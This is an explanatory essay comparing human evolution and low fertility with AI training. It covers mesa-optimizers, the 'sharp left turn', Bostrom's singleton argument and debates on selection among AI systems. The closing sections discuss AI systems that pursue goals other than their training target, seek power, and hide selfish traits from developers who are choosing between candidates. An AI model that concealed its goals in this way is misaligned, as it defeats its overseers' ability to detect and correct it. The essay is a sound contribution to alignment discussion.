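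Many of the people counted in these figures could feed more children than they have. This alone does not show that their fitness is low, because fitness depends on later generations as well as on births.

### Are small families a strategy for more descendants?

Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that an animal breeding as fast as it physically could would do badly, because parents have to divide food and care among their young. Suppose a child's chance of growing up is 90 per cent in a family of one and falls by ten percentage points with each additional child. A family of three then raises 2.1 children on average, a family of five raises 2.5 and a family of eight only 1.6. Parents who stopped at five would leave more descendants than parents who went on.

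Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, before modern healthcare. They found evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children did.

In rich countries today nearly every child survives, so having a small family can increase fitness only later, through the success of the children and grandchildren. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, many early studies of low fertility were theoretical accounts of how this might work. Parents with two children can afford to educate them well and leave them more money. If this advantage passes strongly enough from one generation to the next, it might eventually produce more descendants. This is a demanding requirement, because a couple with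 two children overtakes a couple with four only if each of the two leaves, on average, more than twice as many descendants as each of the four.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the idea on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929. Swedish registers let them find these people's descendants up to the end of 2009. By then the cohort's children and grandchildren had essentially all been born, and the great-grandchildren were still arriving. The researchers estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness as:

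fitness = the sum, over all living descendants, of (r × v)

Here r is the descendant's relatedness to the cohort member, which is one half for a child and one quarter for a grandchild. The number of further children the descendant could expect at Swedish rates in 2009 is v. A daughter past childbearing adds nothing, because her contribution is already counted through her children. A grandson who can expect 1.2 more children adds 0.3.

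Small families did bring economic success. Cohort members from families with seven or more children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower than those from families with one or two, earned less and were much less likely to enter university. The benefit of a small family was greatest in well-off homes. Some of the benefit lasted to the cohort's grandchildren, but the size of the family the cohort members grew up in explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation in the grandchildren's education, compared with 2.0 per cent in the cohort's own.

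Having a small family did not bring more descendants. Children from the largest families were more likely to die young, but in later generations the descendants of small families were no more likely to survive or marry than those of large families, and they had no more children. The cohort members averaged 1.7 children, and their estimated fitness rose almost in a straight line with the number of children they had, even in the largest families. It would have peaked at two or three children if that had been the best number for leaving descendants.

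The study does not show what would have happened if the parents of one child had had five more, because people choose how many children to have, and those who had six may have been healthier or had more help. But this bias would have to be very large to hide a peak at two. The cohort also comes from one part of a rich and peaceful country with generous welfare. If wealth saves a family line mainly during famines or wars, Swedish records since 1915 would not show it. The calculation also leaves out help given to relatives. Since a niece or nephew has a relatedness of one quarter, someone who has one child fewer would have to help siblings raise two extra children to make up for it, which few childless people can have done in a country where most children survive anyway.

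Goodman and colleagues also found that people from well-off families had their first child later, at an average age of 27.2 compared with 25.8. Late births slow the spread of a family's genes in a growing population, as in the Icelandic calculation, but slow their disappearance in a shrinking one. If two families both halve in size each generation, one every 25 years and the other every 30, after 150 years the first is 1/64 of its original size and the second 1/32.

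### Status without extra children

In many pre-industrial societies, men with more wealth or higher status had more children, as one would expect if people converted resources into descendants. In 1986 Daniel Vining pointed out that high-status families in industrial societies had more resources but did not have more children (summarised in Liu and Lummaa, 2013). The title of his paper called this "the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology", the study of social behaviour as a product of natural selection.

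Later records only partly support him. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found that better-off women in Chile had fewer children. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* found that Japanese men with degrees were more likely than other men to have children in every birth cohort except the oldest, born from 1943 to 1947. Japanese women with degrees had fewer children than other women if they were born between 1956 and 1970, but the difference was not statistically significant among those born from 1971 to 1975. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites a strong positive relationship in Sweden between men's scores on the army's cognitive tests and their number of children. Men from well-off families in Uppsala also had more children, largely because poor men were more likely to have none.

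So rich or clever people do not always have the fewest children. Vining's problem remains in a weaker form, because even where better-off people have somewhat larger families, they have far fewer children than their incomes would allow. For this reason, behavioural ecologists have tended to assume that people in industrial countries do not maximise their fitness, and the Swedish result suggests that this assumption is right.

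Goodman and colleagues set out an explanation by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. He argues that selection gave people a drive for wealth and status, and a tendency to weigh having children against it, because for most of our history wealthier and more respected parents raised more surviving children. In a modern economy, parents can usefully spend almost any amount on a child's education, and almost no child dies because they spent less. Parents still want their children to do well by the standards of the people around them, so they have fewer children and spend more on each. The drive for wealth and status therefore no longer leads to more grandchildren. The Uppsala records fit this account closely, since small families there gained status but had fewer descendants, though the records cannot show what the parents wanted.

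### Proxy goals and the execution of adaptations

Wealth and status are proxy goals in this account, and sweetness is a simpler one. In wild fruit a sweet taste went with sugar, so an animal that liked the taste got energy without having to know what energy was. Soft drinks now supply far more sugar than anybody needs, and artificial sweeteners supply the taste with hardly any energy. Couples have always wanted sex for its own sake, and for most of history it often led to pregnancy whether or not they wanted a child. Contraception now lets them have sex with little chance of pregnancy.

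Cosmides and Tooby described organisms as executing adaptations instead of maximising fitness, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, made the phrase popular among AI researchers. The two descriptions predict different behaviour only when conditions change. While conditions stayed the same, an ape that ate sweet fruit because it liked the taste would have gone to the same trees as one that calculated the fruit's reproductive benefit. But a creature that maximised fitness would lose interest in a sweet drink on learning that it contained no energy, whereas one that executes adaptations may enjoy it even more.

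People are plainly closer to executing evolved adaptations than to maximising their fitness. A man who cared only about spreading his genes would give sperm to every clinic that accepted it, and would consider raising two children at great expense a poor use of money. Hardly anyone behaves this way or would want to. Other animals also execute adaptations in new conditions where those adaptations do harm, as a moth does when it circles a lamp. Unlike moths, people can use their intelligence to create the new conditions themselves.

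### The lesson AI researchers draw

Some AI researchers treat this history as a warning. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to score higher on some measure, and these researchers worry that the finished system will pursue something else that happened to go with a high score. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard terms for this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training process a "base optimizer". They call the trained system a "mesa-optimizer", from the Greek for "below", if it itself searches among possible actions for those that serve a goal. That goal may differ from the measure used in training.

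Their example is an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red, so redness indicates a door much as sweetness indicates energy in fruit. The agent may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its training score is the same in both cases. In a maze with blue doors and some other red object, it may walk competently to the wrong place.

Hubinger and colleagues compare natural selection to the base optimizer and human brains to mesa-optimizers. Plants mostly follow fixed responses that selection favoured, but people plan, and so can do things that no ancestor did. People seldom care how common their alleles are, so they can do very badly in terms of fitness, and deciding not to have children is a possible example. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and offer it as "an evocative analogy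 (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". An existence proof shows that behaviour can depart from fitness in this way, but not how often it does or how far it tends to go.

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws a stronger conclusion. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it was pleasant, and given their limited abilities this was enough to produce offspring. Humans became able to understand reproduction and plan for it. They could then have made it their aim, but instead used their new abilities to satisfy the old desires more directly, for instance by inventing condoms. Soares therefore expects an AI's good behaviour to break down just as its abilities increase sharply, an event he calls the "sharp left turn". *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a debate about his argument, makes the more modest claim that in the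 only known case of a process creating general intelligence, the creature did not aim at what the process optimised for, so nobody should expect the two to match by default. Yudkowsky and Soares used the same reasoning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with artificial sweeteners among the examples.

### Is a species of eight billion a failure?

Critics reply that this is an odd way to describe the most numerous large animal ever, livestock aside. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, by Jacob Cannell, measures a species' success by the number of copies of its genes. On that measure, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. Cannell adds that if intelligence regularly led creatures to stop breeding, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations that had died out in that way. Archaeologists have found none,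 although only the descendants of survivors could be here to look. *The Selfish Machine* gets a similar result by weight, putting humans and their livestock at more than 96 per cent of the total for all mammals.

Readers who disputed Cannell's essay answered that selection increases a gene's share of the population relative to the alternatives, not its number of copies. One of them illustrated this with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A have slightly more young than other members of the species, but every copy of A slightly lowers the number of young that everyone has. Gene B has the opposite effects, so its carriers have slightly fewer young but every copy raises everyone's number. A spreads until every member of the species has it, even if the species then dies out, and B disappears. B would spread instead if evolution maximised the total number of copies. Defection spread in the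 prisoner's dilemma for the same reason that A does.

Cannell replied that a species full of gene A would lose ground to other species, so selection between groups works against the gene. His critic accepted that such selection exists but said that nearly all selection happens among genes within one population. Standard theory supports the critic. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* similarly argues that in species that reproduce sexually, selection acts on a gene's share of the species' descendants, regardless of how much the species as a whole grows. For example, an allele that every human carries has a share of 100 per cent whether there are eight billion people or eight thousand.

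The size of a population is also poor evidence of what its members want. One reader noted that cattle outweigh humans in total, but cattle are numerous because people breed them for food, which doesn't require cattle to want offspring. Human population growth likewise shows that farming and medicine kept more children alive, but it is compatible with almost any view about what parents were trying to do.

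Cannell's reply rules out a careless version of the argument, in which human intelligence has already been a disaster for human genes. Intelligence has so far accompanied an enormous increase in the number of copies of those genes. Soares sees the danger in what happens as abilities keep growing. Population growth since contraception became reliable is weak evidence about that, because it came mainly from falling death rates, and births per woman fell over the same period.

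### Whether fitness is a target at all

A second reply disputes the idea that evolution was aiming at fitness. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, by Kaj Sotala, uses the example of somebody who breeds moths to be pale. In a population of 100, 36 moths have two copies of a "light" allele, 48 have one and 16 have none. The breeder lets 36 of the first group breed, 36 of the second and 8 of the third, which raises the light allele's share from 60 per cent to 67.5 per cent. If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each original copy of the light allele leaves an average of 45 copies, and each copy of the dark one leaves 32.5. These numbers are the alleles' fitnesses. They measure how strongly the breeder favoured pale moths, but it would be strange to say that the breeder was aiming at them.

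The same arithmetic applies when birds affect which moths survive. Soot from factories darkened parts of England during the Industrial Revolution, and dark moths became common because they were harder for birds to see. When the air was cleaner, pale moths returned. Sotala concludes that evolution has no single target, since it favours one trait and later its opposite, and that "fitness" is a name for whatever is being favoured at the time. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports part of this. It examines four definitions of fitness, argues that each can be read as a measure of the intensity of selection, and uses this to explain why one can state the theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

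Sotala thinks that people still mostly pursue the many things they were selected to want. These include sex, having children and looking after them, along with other things, and people weigh these desires differently in different circumstances. In a 2022 survey he cites, 22 per cent of people neither had nor wanted children, so the other 78 per cent had or wanted them. People also limited their families long before the contraceptive pill. Sotala quotes an anthropology book on childhood, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, and that among the Ayoreo of Bolivia 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. Foragers have small families because they have to carry their young and feed them well into their teens, while farmers have large ones because they can put children to work. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning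 people to the habits of foragers, in which case small families would be an old response to familiar conditions.

This history counts against the idea that sex alone produced children until contraception broke the link. But it doesn't show that limiting births has the same effect now as it did then. A forager already carrying one small child might lose both by trying to raise a second, so fewer births could mean more surviving children, as in the invented family where five was the best number. In Uppsala, people who had fewer children had fewer descendants. The Ayoreo case is harder to explain this way, because those births often came from brief affairs before a woman settled into a lasting relationship. Still, a mother who waited for a reliable partner may have raised more children in the end.

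One reader agreed with most of Sotala's biology but rejected his conclusion. A breeder chooses a colour first and then arranges which animals reproduce, whereas in the wild, soot and birds determine which moths survive, and the favoured colour follows from that. The favoured colour changed twice in England, and both times it was the one that helped moths survive and reproduce, so it is reasonable to call reproduction the constant and colour the variable.

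This seems right as far as it goes, and it is compatible with what is right in Sotala's argument. By Sober's definition, there was selection for dark colouring in moths because being dark caused them to leave more young. Traits such as colour and eyesight affect fitness, but fitness is not itself a trait that could have been selected for. Seeking fitness could have been selected for only if it were a heritable trait that led to more young, and no ancestor had the concept of fitness. Desires that once led to many descendants now lead to few, though saying that people have betrayed evolution's goal is a figure of speech.

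In the exchange that followed, Sotala accepted a weak version of the AI argument. He agreed that a drive keeps operating regardless of what the process that produced it was selecting for, so a system trained to do one thing in one setting may do something else in another. He denied that the human case shows the change will be drastic. His critic answered that the weak version is enough for the argument, because a drive as general as curiosity or the fear of death does little to determine how it will be satisfied, and a more capable mind will find ways that nobody foresaw.

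### Learning within a lifetime

A third reply is that brains do acquire aims of their own, but evolution is the wrong thing to compare with AI training. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued this in 2023 in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. Real genes cannot each set one connection in the brain, as the genes in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation did. They lay out the brain's general plan, including what feels good or bad, and experience then adjusts the connections over a lifetime. Training an AI system also adjusts connections directly, in small steps, so Pope compares it to a child's learning. He compares evolution to a much slower and less direct process, such as trying out different designs for the training process and keeping the ones that turned out well.

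Pope also explains the sudden growth in human abilities differently. Other apes learn a great deal in a lifetime, and nearly all of it is lost when they die. Once humans could pass on what they learned, knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations with little change in the brain. AI developers already keep what a system has learned and build on it, so on this account they could not get a similar sudden gain by starting to do so.

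If childhood is the right comparison, the gap between training and result looks narrower. Most children who receive affection grow up able to give it, and most people come to care about their friends and families without anyone specifying how. There is still a gap, because the brain rewards, roughly, pleasant sensation and approval, while adults end up wanting specific things, such as a particular house, a certain person's happiness or a finished book. Many would refuse a drug that gave them more pleasure than any of these. Their aims grew out of the rewards, but they don't aim at reward itself. That is encouraging for anyone who likes the aims people end up with, but much less so for a developer who needs a system to have one particular aim.

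Sotala also argues that developers can train a system on one measure throughout, whereas selection kept changing what it favoured. His example is bacteria that make a poison and its antidote. When few bacteria make them, the poison kills competitors and both traits spread. Once all the bacteria are immune, making the poison wastes resources, so selection removes it and then the antidote, and the cycle can start again. His critic compares this to AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that won games early in training could stop working once opponents had learned to answer it. Sotala objects that AlphaGo was rewarded for winning throughout, which could train it to pursue winning as a goal, while ancestral humans acquired a mixture of separate wants.

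Sotala remarks that our ancestors lacked the intelligence to pursue fitness directly, which points to a more important difference between human evolution and AI training. Selection could not have given an ape the aim of spreading its alleles, since no ape could have represented such an aim. An AI system trained on human writing may well have the concept of what its developers want before they start training it to want the same. This makes the human case a weaker guide than Soares suggests. But the human case also shows that having the concept of a goal makes it possible to adopt that goal without being enough to bring this about. People have understood inheritance for more than a century, and understanding it has not made them want to maximise their share of the gene pool.

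### Facts and yardsticks

Much of this dispute would continue even if everyone had the same information, because the participants measure success differently. The table lists each measure with the factual question that evidence could still help answer.

| Yardstick | How humans do by it | Question of fact still open |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Far better than any other ape | When and at what level the population will peak |
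| Share of gene copies | People with small families lose ground to people with large ones | Whether wealth protects family lines in famines or wars |
| Individual motives | Many want children; very few want to spread their alleles | How much a desire for children, as distinct from sex or custom, explains past births |
| Long-run prospects | Unknown | Whether birth rates recover, and whether the species lasts |

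Cannell and his critics agree about the size of the human population and that gene A could spread while its species declined. They disagree about whether to count that as success, which birth records cannot settle. Share of the gene pool is the better measure for explaining evolutionary change, because selection alters it. A person's share also depends on what other people do. If every family in a country has one child, the population shrinks but nobody's genes gain or lose share. A fertility decline across a whole population is therefore evidence that people are not trying to maximise their descendants, but identifying whose share is falling requires comparing families, as the Uppsala registers allow.

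The argument about AI depends mainly on motives. A developer wants to know whether training a system on a measure makes it care about that measure, and population size is barely relevant to that question. Natural selection gave people many aims connected with reproduction but did not make reproduction itself their overriding aim. The evidence for this is clear, though it comes from one species. Whether the connection was close enough to count as a success depends partly on how much loss one could tolerate. A parent who raises and loves two children has kept something that selection favoured, but has had far fewer children than would have left the most descendants.

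The population's long-run prospects are a factual question, but forecasters disagree even about this century. According to Qazinform, the United Nations' medium projection puts the world population's peak at 10.29 billion in 2084, while Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about nine billion around 2056. Both forecasts depend on how many children people not yet born will choose to have, including people in groups where large families are still the norm.

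## Whether intelligence can govern evolution

The biologist Richard Dawkins ended the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by claiming that human beings, alone on earth, can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators". A replicator is anything that spreads by being copied, such as a gene. Couples who use contraception rebel in this sense, but they do not govern evolution, because they don't control which genes other people pass on. To govern it, people would have to choose which traits spread and stop rivals from spreading traits that nobody chose.

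### Acting against inherited desires

In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the psychologist Keith Stanovich developed Dawkins's claim and answered an obvious objection to it, that genes built the brain that rebels against them. Genes cannot control a body's response to each event as it happens, so they have to build a body that can cope. In simple animals they produce fixed responses, which Stanovich compared to a short leash. People are on a much longer leash, because their genes give them general goals and the ability to work out how to reach them. A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, but the sting helps protect relatives in the hive that carry copies of its genes. A person in a similar position can consider whether protecting the group is worth dying for.

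Stanovich credited this freedom to slow, deliberate reasoning, which can overrule quick, automatic responses. He also warned that ideas, like genes, can spread even if they harm the people who carry them. A meme, Dawkins's word for an idea or habit that spreads by imitation, can spread because it is catchy or frightening. Someone who gives up having children to serve a cult is no longer helping to spread their genes, but is helping to spread the cult's memes. Stanovich therefore wanted people to examine their goals, wherever they came from, and decide which to keep.

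People can judge a goal only by other goals they already have, and evolution shaped many of those too. A man may refuse a second slice of cake because he wants to live to see his grandchildren, or to look good on the beach. Much of the rebellion against evolution consists of people acting on some evolved desires rather than others, using reason to see where they conflict. This is enough to make people lower their own fitness, as the Swedish family records suggest. But selection still acts on their behaviour. If a willingness to have few children is heritable, selection will tend to make it rarer.

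### Will large families take over?

The philosopher Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that human desires have not caught up with present conditions. If technology and society stayed as they are, he thinks people would probably evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of birth control. Culture could produce the same result sooner, through groups that value large families. He cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control, in which women had nine children on average.

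Suppose a less extreme group makes up 1 per cent of a population and has 1.5 children per adult, or three per couple. The other 99 per cent have one child per adult, so their numbers stay level. If all the group's children stay, the group grows by 50 per cent each generation. If 30 per cent of them leave, join the majority and have small families, the group grows by only 5 per cent (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05).

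| Generation | Group's share if all children stay | Group's share if 30% leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| 8 | 20.6% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 56.7% | 1.7% |
| 16 | 86.9% | 2.0% |

A group that keeps all its children becomes the majority in 12 generations, while one that loses 30 per cent of them never exceeds 10 per cent of the population. At that share, in a population of 100, the group's ten members have 15 children, of whom 10.5 stay and 4.5 leave, so the group grows by 5 per cent. The other 90 people have 90 children and gain the 4.5 who left, so they also grow by 5 per cent and the shares stop changing. The ceiling is higher if the majority is shrinking, and would be about 44 per cent if the majority had 0.7 children per adult.

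Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, made a similar argument about genes. United Nations forecasters had assumed that once a country's birth rate has fallen, it fluctuates around a fixed long-run level. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with a standard equation for heritable traits:

rise in fertility per generation = h² × (family size of the average child − number of children of the average woman)

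Here h² is heritability, the share of the variation in family size due to genetic differences. Estimates for modern populations mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3. The average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has, because large families contain more of the children. If one woman has one child and another has three, the women average two, but the four children come from families averaging 2.5 (1 + 3 + 3 + 3, divided by 4). Multiplying that difference of 0.5 by a heritability of 0.3 gives the rise in fertility, which would be 0.15 children per woman in a generation.

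With the spread of family sizes that Collins and Page assumed, the gap is always one child. Their model therefore adds about 0.3 children per woman every 30 years in countries where the long fall in birth rates is over. It gives a world fertility rate of 2.21 instead of 1.82 at the end of the century, and a population of 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion in 2100. If most women had close to two children, the gap and the rise in fertility would both be smaller.

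The heritability of fertility seems to be recent. In a study of Danish twins that Collins and Page cite, it was close to zero among women before birth rates fell and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the fall. Once couples could choose how many children to have, inherited differences in how many they wanted could affect how many they had. Collins and Page accept that new ways of living could keep fertility low, and that their model leaves these out.

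Samuel Arenberg and colleagues replied that inheriting a tendency to have large families is not enough to make a population grow. Each adult in a high-fertility group must have, on average, more than one child who keeps the tendency. In the example above, if 40 per cent of children did not keep it, the group would shrink (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), even though children of large families would still have more children than other people. High-fertility groups can also start having fewer children. Arenberg and colleagues found that women's average number of children by age 30 had fallen in all but two of 48 countries, mostly developing countries. If even the highest-fertility groups fall below replacement, the population will shrink no matter how strongly family size is inherited.

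The forecasting record so far gives reason for caution about a rebound in birth rates. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that the rise in rich countries' birth rates at the time was the start of a broad increase towards above-replacement levels. Birth rates have instead reached historic lows in virtually all of these countries, according to *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, which attributes the decline to a change in what adults want from life. Selection may still be having an effect. At 0.3 children per generation, it would have added only about 0.14 children in the 14 years since the forecast, and a change in customs could easily hide so small a rise.

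Cultural inheritance could also produce a rebound. *Composition Beats Collapse* (Galiani and Sosa, 2025) models parents who pass on their traditions, and finds that groups that have many children and lose few of them become a larger share of the population until the total grows. Most of the growth comes from religious communities. The model's result must be sensitive to how many children leave. For example, a group with 1.5 children per adult grows if 30 per cent of the children leave and shrinks if 35 per cent do.

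### Changing what selection favours

People have influenced their own evolution for thousands of years, mostly without knowing it. When herders began to drink milk, adults who could digest it gained an advantage, and the alleles responsible became more common. As in the Baldwin effect, a change in behaviour altered which genes selection favoured.

Medicine has a similar influence. In the earlier example of mutation and selection, a harmful version of a gene that halved its carriers' number of children settled at one copy in 50,000. Suppose a new treatment lets carriers have 95 per cent as many children as others. The harmful version will eventually become ten times as common, at one copy in 5,000, but half of that increase will take about 14 generations, or 350 years. The doctors who developed the treatment would have changed human evolution as a side effect of helping their patients.

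Embryo selection comes closer to control because parents choose which genes to pass on. Doctors fertilise several eggs, test the embryos' DNA and transfer one to the womb. This can be effective against a disease caused by a single known gene, but much less so for a trait such as intelligence. Suppose a polygenic score has a correlation of 0.2 with test results, and parents choose the highest-scoring of five embryos. On average, that embryo will score about 0.8 standard deviations above the average expected for the couple's children, which predicts a gain of about 2.5 IQ points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because scores tend to predict differences less well within families than between unrelated people. Selection would also affect any other traits that the same alleles influence, and it would have little effect on a population in which few families used it.

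Culture can change people much faster than genetic evolution can. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argued in 2021 that it has overtaken genes as the main way in which humans adapt. Parents pass on genes only to their children, whereas people can teach a useful technique to anyone, sometimes within minutes. The Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, fits their claim that culture works faster. A cultural solution can also make a genetic one unnecessary, as spectacles do for short sight. Waring and Wood think that this is shifting human evolution from individuals towards groups, since groups hold much of the knowledge people depend on.

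But change can be fast without being controlled. Customs and companies can spread or disappear without anyone planning it, and governments that want more births have found family size hard to change. Better evidence of control comes from what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the "de-Darwinizing" of culture. According to *The Selfish Machine*, people increasingly design and revise things that once developed with little oversight, such as legal systems and musical instruments. But each designer usually controls only part of a culture, and designers compete with one another.

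### Bostrom's argument for global control

Bostrom's main concern in *The Future of Human Evolution* is that competition could remove what people value even while minds and societies become more complex. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Play, love, art and even consciousness last under competition only while they help their owners compete, or at least do not put them at a disadvantage.
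2. New technology may allow minds without them to compete better.
3. Those minds will then gain resources and numbers unless someone changes the conditions of competition.
4. A country that changes the conditions only within its borders will fall behind countries that do not.
5. Only a power without rivals could therefore protect what people value.

To support the claim about technology, Bostrom imagines that people can scan their brains and run them as computer programs, or "uploads". An upload might buy arithmetic from one specialised program and language from another, and leave even its personal decisions to a third. Uploads that insisted on doing everything themselves would lose out to more efficient rivals. The result might be a rich, technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull, repetitive work. Uploads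 could also copy themselves almost instantly, so their population might double in days, leaving each with barely enough to live on.

Some of what we value might survive as display, like wit in Miller's theory of sexual selection. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough, because uploads would not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly using fewer resources than a lifetime of writing poetry would take.

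He also doesn't think people could prevent such minds from arising. Error-checking could stop random changes when uploads copy themselves, but learning and new combinations of abilities would still produce new types. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could. He proposes changing the fitness function, the rules that determine which types spread. For example, a government could tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise minds that keep the activities we value.

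An invented example shows why he thinks one country could not do this alone. Suppose people who enjoy some leisure increase their wealth by 2 per cent a year, while people who only work increase theirs by 3 per cent. If the first group starts with 99 per cent of all wealth, its share will fall to half after about 470 years. A tax that lowered the workers' growth to 2 per cent would keep each group's share constant. But a country with this tax would grow by 2 per cent a year while a neighbour without it approached 3 per cent, so the same competition would continue between countries.

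Only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, would have no such neighbour. Bostrom's examples include a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine and a shared moral code with a means of enforcement. A singleton could allow great variety as long as it kept the power to step in when a new type threatened the others.

### Feasibility and tyranny

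Bostrom argues only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will continue in a desirable direction, and that global control would be necessary if it did not. He does not claim that either scenario will happen. His argument that competition makes global control necessary is fairly strong if the more efficient minds take resources from everyone else. It is weaker if they merely grow faster, because people who enjoy leisure could then go on living as before while their share of the world's wealth shrank. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster, because minds with worthless lives would be using resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who cares only that good lives continue could disagree, and might be satisfied with secure property rights.

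He replies that such rights might not hold against far more powerful neighbours, and that people's descendants might stop valuing leisure. People who wanted to preserve worthwhile lives might also fail to contribute, since each contribution would make almost no difference and each person could leave it to others. These are good reasons for some collective protection, but they do not show that a singleton is necessary.

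No singleton, a single power governing the whole world, has ever existed. Bostrom points to a long historical trend towards larger political units, which might continue, but a singleton would also have to last. Its officials would compete for promotion, and the most ambitious might rise regardless of what the constitution was meant to protect. If it settled other planets, it would have to control people too far away to supervise. Bostrom suggests giving all settlers and their descendants a built-in desire to obey the basic laws. This would require almost perfect control over inherited motives, which is a large part of what the singleton was supposed to achieve.

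An effective singleton could be worse than one that failed. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) accepts that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and in an earlier paper he warns that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. People can sometimes flee an ordinary tyranny, and rival states can show them that life could be different, but under a bad singleton there would be nowhere to flee and no rival states. Governments have also abused much smaller powers over reproduction. In the twentieth century, Sweden and many American states sterilised people whom officials considered unfit, on the basis of beliefs about heredity that were often wrong. A singleton with mistaken beliefs about which lives were worthwhile could impose them on everybody, with no rival to correct it.

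Bostrom leaves open whether people should try to create a singleton now. That caution seems right, because any singleton powerful enough to govern evolution would bring a danger of permanent oppression, while nobody knows whether competition would eliminate what we value.

### Land's claim that selection favours intelligence itself

The British philosopher Nick Land also expects competition to eliminate human values, but he welcomes this. He thinks selection ultimately favours minds whose aim is to become more intelligent. He opposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The usual example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

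*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that defends a version of Land's view, accepts that such a machine is possible but argues that it would do badly against rivals. It would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and refuse improvements to its own mind that might change its goal. A rival that valued greater capability for its own sake would not have to do either. The essay adds that human desires have broadened as people learned more, so that an urge to explore the next valley has led to maps of radiation from the early universe.

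Selection does not reliably favour greater intelligence among living things, since thinking uses energy and most successful lineages have never evolved a large brain. A reader of the essay cited ants and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might likewise defeat a few brilliant ones. The author replied that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. This shows that intelligence can win a direct conflict, but ants can go on thriving without winning one.

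A paperclip maker could also pursue intelligence as a means, spending a million years acquiring knowledge and resources before turning to paperclips once it had no rivals left. The essay replies that keeping the original goal would still put it at some disadvantage, but nobody has measured its size. A small disadvantage might matter over many generations of competition but hardly matter if one machine gained control early. The essay calls this early victory the crux of the dispute. It argues that a machine in control would still need great intelligence to stay there. This is plausible, but the machine could need intelligence without having it as a final aim.

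Even if Land's forecast is right, it gives no reason to welcome the result. Bostrom imagines a plague that kills every mammal. The plague would have proved fitter than the mammals, but the outcome would not be good. Land regards intelligence as valuable in itself, and he needs an argument for this that does not depend on what survives.

### Selection among AI systems

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI systems and tend to make them selfish. *The Selfish Machine* explains that he relies on Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems differ, developers copy features from old systems into new ones, and some systems are more widely adopted. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and governments to hand more decisions to the most effective systems, and he expects those systems to tend to be deceptive and seek power.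 Because software can change and copy itself far faster than animals breed, he thinks selection could act on it very quickly.

*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, replies that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. Dog breeding meets them too, yet many breeds have become gentle and obedient because people seldom breed from a dog that bites. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided what to train and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. Developers can also borrow ideas from rivals and redesign a system from scratch, whereas animals evolve mostly through small inherited changes.

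Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select the deadliest AI system. People also don't always get the traits they select for, particularly when companies are in a hurry. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition because customers and regulators demanded it. But regulators know fairly well how a reactor can fail, while AI systems have far more uses and engineers understand much less about how they work. Boudry and Friederich also point out that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes, but the animals they bred could not work out which traits the breeders wanted and fake them, as an AI system might.

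A system that understood how its developers chose between candidates might hide the traits they were trying to remove. Boudry and Friederich call this argument partly circular, because a system would already have to be selfish to deceive people for its own benefit. That is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing, but it is less reassuring about safety. A selfish aim might arise by accident in training and then survive because the system hid it. Developers who reject every system that appears selfish may keep some harmless systems and some selfish ones that hide it well.

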